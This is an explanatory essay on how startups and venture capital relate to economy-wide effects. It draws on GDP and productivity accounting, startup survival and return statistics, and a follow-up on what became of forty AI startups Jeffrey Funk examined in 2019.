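# Startups, established firms and public laboratories in innovation, and how fast AI will affect the economy

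## What counts as an effect on the whole economy

Startups are young companies that aim to grow fast on a new product, usually with money from outside investors. Much of what people expect from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from their promises. Sceptics claim that startups rarely change a whole economy quickly, so forecasts based on what AI startups promise tend to put the effects too early. Jeffrey Funk, who writes on the economics of new technologies, made a similar argument in 2019. The best evidence against the claim is that a few AI companies went from almost no revenue to tens of billions of dollars a year by late 2026. Whether this refutes the claim depends on what it means to change a whole economy. Economists usually mean that national output, or output per worker, becomes visibly different from what it would otherwise have been, and a company can sell a great deal without causing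 that.

### The basic terms

Google was a startup in 1999, when it was about a year old and two venture capital firms paid $25 million for part of its shares. Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in startups in exchange for shares, which they hope to sell later for far more. An established firm, which economists call an incumbent, already sells in its market, as General Motors does in cars. Some studies set the cutoff at five years of age, so a six-year-old software company counts as established even if it has never earned a profit. A public laboratory is a research laboratory that a government owns or mainly funds, such as the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

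Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of national output. The St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a data page from a regional branch of the US central bank, defines it as the market value of the goods and services that "labor and property located in the United States" produce. The output of a Japanese-owned car factory in Kentucky therefore counts towards US GDP. When a company designs a chip in California and pays a factory in Taiwan to make it, the design work counts towards US GDP and the manufacturing towards Taiwan's.

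Adding up every company's sales would overstate output, because the total would include flour once at the mill and again inside the loaf. Statisticians avoid this by using value added, a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and spends $40 on flour and electricity has a value added of $60. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP, defines it this way in notes that the data site DatasetIQ reprints, and adds an equivalent definition from the buyers' side:

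GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports carry a minus sign because the first three items already include foreign-made goods, which somebody has to take out again.

Productivity is output relative to what goes into producing it. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technological progress: if a warehouse ships 5% more parcels with the same staff and the same machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 5%. For a whole economy, economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

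growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. If output grows 3%, capital 4% and hours 1%, and capital's share is one third, the remainder is 3 − 1.33 − 0.67, or 1%. Labour productivity in this example grows about 2%, and half of that comes from giving each worker more equipment. Businesses can therefore raise the economy's output per hour for a while by buying many computers, without finding better ways to produce anything.

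### How large the US economy is

US GDP was about $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the estimate the St. Louis Fed published in July. One percent of that is about $325 billion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in the next quarter at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars, which would bring GDP to roughly $33 trillion.

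Part of that 6.2% is inflation. Real GDP, which excludes price changes, grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if one quarter's growth continued for a year, so the economy produced only about 1.1% more from July to September than in the previous three months. A single quarter is a poor guide to slow changes. The St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED Graph* (2026) gives annual rates of 0.2%, 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3% for the four quarters ending in the third quarter of 2026, which compound to about 2.3% growth over the year. That is below the average since 1947, which economist James Hamilton's Econbrowser post *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives as 3.1%.

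The bureau also revises its estimates. It first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised it by 0.9 percentage points four weeks later. That revision is roughly $70 billion of output at an annual rate. A company that adds $10 billion to the economy over a year has done something remarkable, but its contribution would be too small to detect in GDP.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in March 2026 that labor productivity, or output per hour, had grown 2.2% a year over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. It had raised the figure from 2.0% after finding that people worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it first estimated, while its estimate of output stayed the same. Here too, growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. In the third quarter of 2025, the annual rate was 5.2%. Total factor productivity normally grows more slowly than output per hour because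 it excludes the effect of additional equipment.

If productivity across the whole economy grew 2.2% a year, one year's growth would add about $700 billion of output from the same hours of work. To double normal productivity growth, AI would have to add another $700 billion in the first year, then a further gain of that size on top of that in every year the doubling lasted.

### Three ways a company can move GDP

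A company contributes to national output most directly through its own value added, which can be very small even when the company is worth a great deal to its owners. A hypothetical startup that sells $100 million of software a year and spends $90 million renting computers from other firms has a value added of $10 million, about one part in three million of US GDP. If investors who expect it to grow pay $200 million for a tenth of its shares, the whole company is valued at $2 billion. None of that $2 billion counts as output, because buying shares only transfers ownership of an asset, at a price that reflects the profits buyers hope for in later years.

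Even the $10 million may not be a gain to the country. Suppose the startup's customers used to buy similar software from an established firm with the same sales and costs. The established firm loses $10 million of value added, the startup gains it, and GDP does not change, even though the startup's founders are now rich.

When a bank pays $1 million for a year's subscription to an AI service, the AI company's value added rises by up to $1 million and the bank's falls by $1 million, because the subscription is an input the bank buys from another firm. Total value added changes only if the bank then produces more, or if it needs fewer staff and supplies and other firms use the ones it frees up. An AI company's revenue from business customers is therefore a poor measure of what it adds to GDP. It could be far too high, if the customers get nothing out of the product, or far too low.

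GDP misses the value of free products for a different reason. It is built on market prices, and a free product has a price of zero. Suppose 10 million people use a free translation app, and each would pay $50 a year for it. They are better off by $500 million a year, but their use of the app adds nothing to consumer spending. If 2 million of them also cancel a paid dictionary that cost $40, consumer spending falls by $80 million until they spend the money on something else. GDP then returns to its earlier level, and people have the app as well as whatever they bought with the savings. An app that carries advertising does have revenue, but that depends on what advertisers will pay, which may be very different from what users would pay. A technology can therefore bring large benefits that a measure of welfare should count but a forecast of GDP growth should leave out.

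The second way a company can raise GDP is by making its customers more productive. The gain equals the share of the economy that benefits multiplied by the size of the benefit. If firms that produce 10% of GDP come to produce 5% more with the same labour and capital, GDP rises by 0.5%, or about $160 billion a year. The seller might collect only a small part of that, so a company with modest sales could have a large effect on the economy. Most people who predict that AI will transform the economy have this kind of effect in mind. It also depends on what thousands of other firms do with the product. Those firms have usually taken a long time to benefit from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which most industries can use but which need further inventions and reorganisation before they raise productivity. Spread over ten years, the 0.5% gain in the example would add 0.05 percentage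 points a year to a growth rate of 2.2%.

A third way a company can affect the whole economy is by setting off investment, which can happen before its product has helped any customer. Expectations about AI have led firms to build data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, and the construction and equipment count as investment in GDP. The effect already shows in US figures. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision of growth to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, fuelled by the AI buildout and software. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the first estimate, the fastest since 2020, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%.

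Those growth rates overstate the contribution to GDP because, as Econbrowser points out, much of the spending went on imported goods. If a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for chips from abroad, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and US GDP rises by the remaining $4 billion. Real final sales to private domestic purchasers, which cover consumer spending and private fixed investment wherever the goods come from, give a rough sense of the gap. They grew at a rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, against 4.3% for GDP. Imports account for only part of the difference, since GDP also includes exports, inventories and government spending. Data centres may also have reduced other investment at home. Rainey reports that home building shrank at a rate of 3.3% and says that data centres crowded it out.

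Investment in data centres adds to GDP growth only while it keeps rising. If firms spend $300 billion one year and $400 billion the next, the increase adds $100 billion to GDP, minus whatever is spent on imports. If they spend $400 billion again the year after, the contribution to growth is zero. A data centre also adds the same amount to GDP in the year it is built whether it later runs at full capacity or stands empty. Heavy investment is therefore good evidence that investors believe AI companies' promises, but much weaker evidence that they are right to believe them.

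Still, expectations about AI visibly affected US growth within four years of ChatGPT's release. That is quick, and it weakens the broadest form of the sceptical claim. The claim is more plausible when limited to customers' productivity, and that is the version worth testing.

### Inventing, selling and using

Arguments about startups often mix up three questions: who invents a technology, who sells it, and who uses it. The barcode shows that the answers can be very different. Norman Woodland and Bernard Silver, academics at the Drexel Institute of Technology in Philadelphia, applied for a patent on the idea in 1949. Engineers at IBM designed the version that American shops adopted, and NCR, an old maker of cash registers, supplied equipment to the Ohio supermarket that scanned the first product in 1974. Most of the savings came at the checkouts of established supermarkets. The whole process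 took more than 25 years, and no startup played a leading part in it.

Each question also needs different evidence. Patents and research papers are evidence of who invents. Revenue is evidence of who sells, but very little can be learned from it about invention. A public laboratory may sell nothing, and because its research has no market price, statisticians count it in GDP at roughly what it cost, whether or not anything came of it. The benefits appear years later in the accounts of companies that may never have heard of the laboratory. To learn about use, one has to look at output per hour in the industries that bought the technology.

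Lasting sales of an AI product are a sign of real gains among customers, because a firm that renews an expensive subscription year after year presumably thinks it gets back at least what it pays. Sales are weaker evidence of gains when customers are still experimenting, or when they buy because their competitors have. A fast-growing AI company has shown that it can sell, and perhaps that it can invent, but a forecast of national productivity also needs an estimate of how soon its customers will change the way they work.

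## How many funded startups succeed, and how unevenly

Few new companies ever sell enough to affect a national economy through their customers' productivity. Most close within ten years, though a handful grow enormously. Fewer than one in 200 raise venture capital, and more than half of those lose money for their investors.

### How long new businesses last

On average from 1994 to 2022, 67.7% of new American businesses with employees survived at least two years, 49.2% five years, 33.9% ten years and 25.5% fifteen, according to the US Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026). The risk of closing falls with age. Of the businesses that reach five years, 69.5% also reach ten, and of those that reach ten, 76.1% reach fifteen.

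These rates change little over time. Axios (2025), using federal data, reported that 51.6% of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024, even though the period included the pandemic. *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024) gives a ten-year survival rate that is also close to the long-run average. Rates vary more between places, with five-year survival at 57.6% in West Virginia and 41.1% in Washington state.

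Survival data are a rough guide to startups, because they cover every kind of business. They also count establishments, which are usually single physical locations (Grimoldby, 2026, *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*). A supermarket chain's new branch counts as a new establishment, although nobody has founded a company. A café that closes because its owner retires looks the same in the data as one that went bankrupt. Most of these businesses never tried to grow fast, and most that survive stay small. Establishments less than a year old made up 11% of the US total in March 2025 but employed 3% of private-sector workers. Those that opened before March 1993 made up 14% and employed 38%.

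### Who gets venture capital

Under 0.5% of US firms ever receive venture capital, according to Lerner and Nanda's *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020). They report that a few thousand companies raise it for the first time each year, compared with more than 600,000 business starts. Even among firms that filed for a patent, only 7% went on to raise venture capital, according to a study they cite by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist.

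The number has since grown. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report from a data company and the US venture industry's trade association, estimates that 5,674 companies raised a first round in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would pass 10,000 for the first time. That would be more than 1.5% of business starts, although the count includes "pre-seed" rounds, which can be very small.

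### What investors got back

The best evidence on how funded startups turn out comes from Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014). They used a commercial database to find every US startup that raised its first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009. For each startup, they divided the total investors received at exit by the total investors had put in. Investors exit when the company is sold, lists on the stock market or goes bankrupt, and they are either paid out or write off their money.

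About 55% of the startups ended at a loss, and about 39% returned between one and five times the money invested. The other 6% returned more than five times the money and produced about half of all gross returns. These figures leave out fees and the time investors had to wait. A fivefold return is about 38% a year over five years, but about 17% a year over ten.

The database often had no price for the exit, so Kerr and colleagues assumed that acquisitions with no reported price returned 1.5 times the money invested. That is generous, since they believed most of these were fire sales, and it may make the 55% too low. They also assumed that startups still listed as private, but with no new funding for three years, returned a quarter of the money. This could make the 55% too high, because a profitable company may not need new funding. They report that their results hold under a wide range of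 assumptions, including an average return of twice the money in these cases, which they call implausible. Presumably they mean their results on how concentrated the returns are, since the share of startups that lost money must depend at least somewhat on how one counts the missing cases.

Other data show a similar pattern. Sahlman, whom Kerr and colleagues cite, found that 11 early-stage venture firms lost money on 64% of their investments and made about 60% of their gross returns from the 8% that returned more than five times the money invested. Kerr and colleagues also had access to the records of one large, successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Even this firm lost money on 62% of its investments.

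Partners at the firm scored each startup when they first invested in it. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in returns. Startups that did extremely well had received much the same scores as startups that failed. In a separate sample of angel investors, who invest their own money, the correlation was below 0.1.

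Both samples include only startups that investors chose to fund, so the investors may still have been good at rejecting hopeless ones. But they could not pick the winners from among plausible candidates, even though they had met the founders and studied the business plans. Someone who has only read a company's announcements is unlikely to do better.

Google shows how hard it is to predict which startups will succeed, and how much a successful one can return. When Sequoia Capital invested half of the $25 million Google raised in 1999, Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated web search, and Bessemer, another leading venture firm, had declined to invest. By the time Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, the investment had returned 320 times its cost, enough to cover the total loss of 319 other investments of the same size.

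A company can survive even if its investors lose money, so Kerr and colleagues also used Census Bureau data to follow companies that first appeared between 1986 and 1997. They matched each venture-backed company with others that had the same industry, starting year and initial number of employees. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had shut down, compared with 66% of the others. But the venture-backed survivors employed 3.64 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed 0.67 times as many. The average venture-backed survivor was therefore almost 15 times as large as the average company in its group had been at the start, and the average survivor in the comparison group was about twice as large.

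The data show that a high failure rate can go together with a large increase in total employment. But venture capital may not have caused that growth, since investors may have chosen companies that would have grown anyway. Matching on industry and size cannot rule this out.

### Why frequent failure can be good investing

Kerr and colleagues use an example to explain why sensible investors fund companies that will probably fail. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, but is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is 1% of $10,000 minus $110, or −$10, so nobody should fund it.

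Now suppose a test can show whether the project is promising. One project in ten passes. Those that pass have a 10% chance of success, and those that fail have none. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but investors can now avoid spending the $110 on projects that fail the test. A project that passes is worth $890, which is 10% of $10,000, less the $110 investment. Since only one in ten passes, the test is worth $89, and investors should run it whenever it costs less than that.

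If the test costs $20, an investor could run it on 1,000 such projects for $20,000. About 100 would pass, and completing them would cost $11,000. About ten of those would succeed, returning a total of $100,000. The investor would spend $31,000 and more than triple the money, even though about 990 of the 1,000 projects would fail. Completing all 1,000 without a test would cost $110,000 and lose $10,000.

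Venture capital firms work in roughly this way. They pay for a prototype first, then perhaps for a trial with customers, and invest large sums only if the results are good. A startup's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how far it has come. In the example, the chance is 1% before the test and 10% after it. The 55% loss rate applies to startups at their first round and would be too pessimistic for a company that has already passed several tests.

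Cheaper tests can also raise the failure rate, because they make it worth funding startups that are less likely to succeed. Kerr and colleagues quote industry observers who said that an internet company that once cost $5 million to set up could start for under $50,000 by 2014. Plentiful money has a similar effect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf separately found that startups funded in booms failed more often than others, but that those that succeeded were worth more. A wave of failures after a boom is therefore weak evidence that the technology was worthless.

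### What the successful startups became

The few funded startups that succeed make up a large part of the stock market's younger companies. Lerner and Nanda studied 4,109 stock market listings between 1995 and 2018, all by nonfinancial companies founded in 1980 or later. Venture capitalists had backed 47% of these companies, roughly a hundred times the share of all firms they back. Of the 1,044 companies still listed at the end of 2019, 56% were venture-backed, and these did 89% of the group's recorded research and development.

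This is strong evidence against dismissing startups because most of them fail. The 89% figure shows that venture-backed startups can grow into companies that do a great deal of research, but it doesn't show that startups do most research. It leaves out companies founded before 1980, such as IBM, Intel and Microsoft, as well as companies that never listed their shares and all public laboratories. It also covers only recorded research spending, and 28% of the companies without venture backing reported none. By 2019, many of the companies behind the figure had become established firms, including Google, which was 21 years old.

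It is hard to establish whether venture capital makes companies more inventive or just finds inventive ones. Lerner and Nanda describe two attempts. In 1979 the US government made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital, for reasons unrelated to any particular invention. Kortum and Lerner found that the resulting increase in venture funding led to more patents. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend found that companies did better after new airline routes made it easier for their existing investors to visit them. Both results suggest that venture capital has some effect of its own, but neither measures how much of the 89% that effect explains.

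### A narrow band of technologies

Venture capital suits only some kinds of invention. A typical fund has to return its investors' money after about ten years, so it needs companies it can sell or take public well before then. Lerner and Nanda argue that this draws funds to ideas whose prospects are very uncertain at first but become clear quickly and cheaply. Software fits well because a small team can release a basic version within months and see whether anyone pays for it. But a company with a new way of making cement or storing electricity may have to build a full-sized plant before it knows the running costs.

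Biotechnology is a partial exception, since drugs take years to develop. Drug trials and the rules on who pays for medicines let investors estimate what a successful drug would be worth. Kerr and colleagues point out that large pharmaceutical companies also buy promising drugs partway through development, so early investors do not have to pay for the whole process.

Venture investments in software returned 24% a year before fees between December 1991 and September 2019, compared with 17% for hardware, 13% for health care and 2% for clean technology, according to the Sand Hill Econometrics indexes that Lerner and Nanda report. At those rates, $1 million would grow over ten years to about $8.6 million in software and about $1.2 million in clean technology.

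Venture capital is concentrated in a few fields. Charles River Ventures, founded in 1970, backed 18 companies in its first four years, including one working on birth control for dogs and another building pig-farming systems. Fewer than half were in communications, information technology or human health care. By December 2019, about 90% of the companies it listed were in information technology. Across the industry, the ten most common patent classes accounted for 48% of venture-backed companies' patents from 2008 to 2017, compared with 24% of other patents.

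Lerner and Nanda worry that good ideas in energy and materials go unfunded as a result, though they admit this part of their argument is more speculative. Low returns in clean technology could also mean that the ideas were poor, or that their benefits went to people who did not pay for them. Whatever the reason, venture-backed startups do little to develop new technology for large parts of the economy, such as construction, farming and heavy manufacturing, though they can still affect those industries by selling them software.

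### One startup's chances and everyone's chances

A technology can succeed even if almost every company that works on it fails. If each of N startups has the same chance p of success, and their results are independent of one another, then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The term in brackets is the chance that one startup fails, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N fail. If each startup has a 6% chance of a fivefold return, as in Kerr and colleagues' data, a fund that backs 20 has a 71% chance of at least one. Changing an industry is much harder than returning five times the money, so the table gives the chance of at least one success for smaller, illustrative values of p.

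| Chance for each startup | 100 startups | 1,000 startups | 10,000 startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A particular startup can be almost certain to fail to transform medicine even if some startup will probably succeed. A forecast based on one company's promises should therefore use p, the chance that a single company succeeds, and one about the whole field something closer to the formula for the chance that at least one does.

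The formula can be badly wrong, though, because startups in the same field are not independent. They often rely on the same technology, sell to the same customers and need money from the same investors. Suppose the underlying technology has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each of 1,000 startups has a 0.2% chance of success, and if it does not, they all fail. Each startup's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63% to 43%. With 10,000 startups it is about 50%, and adding more cannot raise it above that.

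Dependence can also raise the chance that at least one startup succeeds. If customers are certain to settle on exactly one of 1,000 equally promising products, each startup has a 0.1% chance of success, but the chance that one of them succeeds is 100%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many startups there are, why they might fail, and whether they would all fail for the same reason.

### AI startups

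AI companies took 50.9% of US venture money in 2024, according to the trade association's yearbook, NVCA (2026). PitchBook and NVCA put the share at 65.5% in 2025 and 86% in the first half of 2026, when AI companies raised $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion total. That half-year total already exceeded the total for all of 2025.

The share then fell somewhat. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts it at 82.7% of $515.8 billion for the first three quarters. That implies nearly 70% in the third quarter alone, if the earlier totals have not changed. The global share that quarter was similar, at almost two thirds, according to *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026).

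Most of this money went to very few companies. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies raised $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook and NVCA's report for that quarter. That was 73% of the US total, which GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) gives as $267.2 billion. Some headline amounts also overstate the new money. For example, Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier.

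Rounds of less than $100 million brought in 12.5% of startup funding in the first half of 2026, down from 43.8% in 2024, but the dollar amount hardly changed. These rounds brought in about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual pace of about $103 billion. The growth in funding has therefore come almost entirely from rounds of $100 million or more.

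The largest AI companies should therefore be judged by different base rates from the rest. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a group of similar past cases, and almost no private companies have raised tens of billions of dollars before. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in the PitchBook and NVCA report, compares investing in these companies to financing infrastructure. They have already passed many tests that most startups fail, and a few have grown extraordinarily fast. The 55% loss rate is a poor guide to the prospects of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is a reasonable starting point for the thousands of smaller AI companies that have just raised their first round.

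Returns will probably be even more concentrated than in the past. In mid-2026, PitchBook and NVCA expected three exits together to be worth more than all exits by US venture-backed companies since 2000. These were the stock market listing of SpaceX, which had merged with the AI company xAI, and the planned listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. PitchBook and NVCA also warned that even if AI meets expectations, many investors who paid high prices for other AI companies may lose money.

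It is too early to calculate a failure rate comparable to the 55% for AI startups funded since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because they have had at most four years and most have not reached an exit. Of the AI companies that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1% had raised a second by mid-2026, compared with 6.9% of other companies. This is weak evidence that their products are better, because investors who are eager to own AI companies will also fund second rounds more readily.

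Startups funded in the 2021 boom show that failure can take years to become visible. At the end of 2025, 41% of US unicorns, which are private companies valued at $1 billion or more, had raised no money since at least 2022, according to PitchBook and NVCA. Their official valuations can stay unchanged for years because no new investor has set a price. Existing shareholders often accept much less when they sell to other investors. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports an average discount of 59.1% for companies that last raised money in 2021. Any failure rate for recent AI startups that counts only closures will be too low, because some companies that still look healthy have already lost most of their value.

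## Forty well-funded AI startups of 2019 and what became of them

AI startups funded since ChatGPT's release are too young to judge, but a group studied in 2019 has had seven years to show results. In *AI and Economic Productivity*, Funk (2019) examined 40 well-funded American AI startups and found it very hard to feel confident that any of them would give the US economy a big boost over the next decade. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published the article in December 2019 and updated it in February 2020. Funk had taught the economics of new technology at the National University of Singapore until he retired two years before the article came out. One of the 40 startups was OpenAI, which released ChatGPT less than three years after the article was published.

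### The forecasts Funk was answering

Consultancies were predicting enormous gains from AI at the time. As Funk reports them, Accenture expected AI to double growth rates in 12 developed countries by 2035 and to raise labour productivity by as much as a third. PwC expected it to add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and McKinsey expected it to add $13 trillion. McKinsey also estimated in 2018 that AI techniques had the potential to create between $3.5 trillion and $5.8 trillion of value a year in 19 industries. That last estimate is hard to check because the potential could have existed even if the gains never came.

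Funk mainly objected that McKinsey had often extrapolated from startups' claims about themselves. For example, McKinsey predicted a 10% improvement in energy efficiency in the UK and elsewhere, based on the reported successes of DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and Nest, a maker of smart thermostats. DeepMind had announced in 2016 that its software cut the cooling bill of a Google data centre by 40%. Three years later, Funk could find no evidence of important gains at other data centres, and DeepMind's talks with the British electricity network operator National Grid had broken down. The British government had also lowered its estimate of what a smart meter saves a household, from £26 a year to £11.

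This forecast generalised too far from one result. The 40% saving applied to one part of the energy use of one building, which belonged to the same corporate group as DeepMind. Saving 10% of a country's energy would require similar savings in houses, shops and steelworks, whose owners would all have to buy the software and use it well.

But Funk traces only one of McKinsey's estimates, the one for energy, to particular companies, and he doesn't show that Accenture or PwC worked in the same way. DeepMind and Nest both belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so they are weak evidence about startups. He also relies too much on their losses. DeepMind lost $571 million on revenue of $125 million in 2018, and Nest lost $621 million on revenue of $726 million in 2017, but those losses don't measure how much the companies' customers gained.

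Two days after the article appeared, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, published a reply. *AI Revolution or Evolution* (ACM SIGAI, 2019) objected that many of the examples did not look like real AI, since calling a product "smart" does not make it AI. That is a fair criticism of the evidence on smart meters, which mainly measure and report a home's electricity use. It applies less to the 40 startups, although Funk noted that some startups, to attract investors, exaggerated the role of AI in their plans.

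### How he chose and sorted the startups

Funk took names from lists of leading startups in Crunchbase, *Fortune* and *Datamation*. He kept companies that had a valuation above $1 billion or had raised more than $70 million by selling shares. (The heading of his table gives the cutoff as $100 million, but nine of the companies in it had raised less.) The table lists a valuation or sale price of at least $1 billion for 12 companies and the amount raised for the other 28. He chose American companies because the United States has the longest record of successful startups, and he reasoned that if AI startups were going to transform industries anywhere, they would probably do it there.

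He put 17 of the 40 in basic computer hardware and software, including OpenAI, the chip designer Wave Computing and seven cybersecurity companies. Another eight automated particular tasks. Of the remaining 15, three were in health care, three in finance, three in transport, two in agriculture or synthetic biology, and four in fields of their own, such as music recognition.

The eight automation companies seemed to him the most promising, because spreadsheets and computer-aided design had already made accountants and engineers much more productive. But three of the eight sold software for sales and marketing, which he considered often zero-sum. If better software helps one car dealer win 50 customers from another, total car sales stay the same. Another company worked on recruitment, where he expected modest gains. The other four included Automation Anywhere and UiPath, which sell robotic process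 automation, or software that does routine office work such as copying figures from invoices into accounts. None of the four helped engineers or architects design things. He suggested that the established firm Autodesk might be too strong in that market, or the technology too immature.

He took the 17 basic computing companies as a sign that large gains were many years away, since other firms would first have to build useful products with these companies' tools. The seven cybersecurity companies would make the internet safer, but he saw their growth mostly as a rising cost of doing business online. A company that doubles its security spending because attacks have doubled produces no more than before.

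The list included few companies in some of the largest parts of the economy. None worked on housing, the biggest item in American household spending, and only one was developing driverless passenger cars. Three worked in health care, and Funk cited the physician Robert Wachter's argument that computers are much harder to introduce there than in other industries.

Funk admitted that these judgements were subjective and turned to profits as a more objective measure. Private companies publish little about their profits, so he used figures for technology companies in general. Of those that went public in 1980, 76% were profitable, compared with 17% of those that went public in 2018. He expected most of the 40 startups to stay private for some time, and to be unprofitable if they did go public.

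About OpenAI he wrote that the vagueness of its mission, "Benefiting all of humanity", suggested that specific useful products would take many years.

### What happened to them

The table covers 26 of the 40 startups. For those that were sold or went public, it gives the year that happened, and some may have changed owners since.

| Outcome | Companies | Number | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
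| Closed or went bankrupt | Sentient (2019), Wave Computing (2020), Zymergen (2023) | 3 | 12% |
| Bought by another company, or agreed to be | Flatiron (2018), Cylance (2018), Ayasdi (2019), Endgame (2019), Shape Security (2020), Zoox (2020), Trifacta (2022), Vicarious (2022), Orbital Insight (2024), Uptake (2026) | 10 | 38% |
| Listed on the stock market | CrowdStrike (2019), Upstart (2020), UiPath (2021), ZipRecruiter (2021), SoundHound (2022), Tempus (2024) | 6 | 23% |
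| Still private | OpenAI, Tanium, Indigo Agriculture, Automation Anywhere and Avant (in 2026), Nuro and DataRobot (in 2025) | 7 | 27% |

The count leaves out the other 14, among them Dataminr, Algolia and H2O. These probably include a larger share of private companies than the 26 do, because sales, listings and bankruptcies make news and staying in business does not. Even if all 14 had closed, 17 of the 40, or 43%, would have failed. That is still far below the rate in the Census data that Kerr and colleagues studied, where 75% of venture-backed companies had shut down, although those data followed companies from their start and for longer.

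Few of these companies closed, but that does not mean most did well. Zymergen, which engineered microbes to make chemicals, listed in 2021, sold itself to Ginkgo Bioworks the next year for about a tenth of its value at listing, and was bankrupt by 2023. Wave Computing came out of bankruptcy as MIPS, the name of a chip designer it had bought earlier. Both could look healthier in a count that ended in a different year.

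A sale can also be either a success or a rescue. Funk's list includes two companies that established firms had already bought: the drug company Roche paid $1.9 billion for Flatiron, and BlackBerry paid $1.4 billion for Cylance. Six years later, BlackBerry agreed to sell Cylance for $160 million in cash and some shares. Amazon bought Zoox, the developer of driverless passenger cars, for well under half of what investors had valued it at in 2018.

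The latest sale is of Uptake, whose software predicts when vehicles will break down. Investors had valued it at $2.3 billion. Fleet Maintenance's *Bosch to acquire Uptake to expand predictive maintenance capabilities for fleets* (2026) reports that the German engineering firm Bosch announced in March 2026 that it planned to buy Uptake, and CIMdata's *Bosch strengthens U.S. mobility services portfolio* (2026) says the two companies agreed not to disclose the price. Kerr and colleagues believed that most acquisitions without a reported price were fire sales. This one may not have been, but the price was probably not above $2.3 billion, because both companies would have benefited from publicizing that.

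Several of the private companies have real businesses, but investors have lost enthusiasm for them. Tanium, which helps large organisations monitor and control their computers, has revenue of $700 million a year at its recent rate, according to Stock Analysis' *Tanium Stock* (2026). Its official valuation is still the $9 billion of 2021, but its share price fell by more than half in the three years to September 2026. Avant, an online lender, made its seventeenth rated sale of notes backed by its loans, worth $200 million, according to the credit rating agency KBRA (2026). Indigo Agriculture, which treats seeds with microbes, has done worse. It split its business into two units after three rounds of layoffs, according to Agriculture Dive's *Indigo Ag restructures, splits sustainability and biologicals units*.

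### Almost all the value is in two companies

Recent prices are available for five of the 12 companies that Funk listed at $1 billion or more.

| Company | Value in Funk's list | Recent value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.0 billion | $1,250 billion (November 2026) | 1,250 times as much |
| CrowdStrike | $3.4 billion | $235 billion (November 2026) | 69 times as much |
| Automation Anywhere | $2.6 billion | about $2 billion (January 2026) | down 23% |
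| Tanium | $6.5 billion | $3.3 billion (May 2026) | down 49% |
| Indigo Agriculture | $3.5 billion | $0.2 billion (July 2026) | down 94% |
| All five | $17.0 billion | about $1,490 billion | 88 times as much |

The OpenAI figure comes from Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The CrowdStrike figure is the company's stock market value as given by 24/7 Wall St. The other three figures are estimates based largely on trades between private shareholders. They come from Access IPOs' *Automation Anywhere IPO* (2026), TrueUp (2026) for Tanium, and TrueUp's *Indigo Ag* (2026).

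OpenAI makes up 84% of the five companies' combined value and CrowdStrike 16%. The other three together make up less than half of one percent and have lost 56% of their value since Funk's list. An investor with equal stakes in all five would have made a large profit, even though the median company, Automation Anywhere, lost about a quarter of its value. Venture returns usually come from a few companies, and this is an extreme case.

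The result hardly depends on the 35 companies missing from the table. If they were worth $200 billion together, OpenAI would still account for 74% of the total and the top two for 88%.

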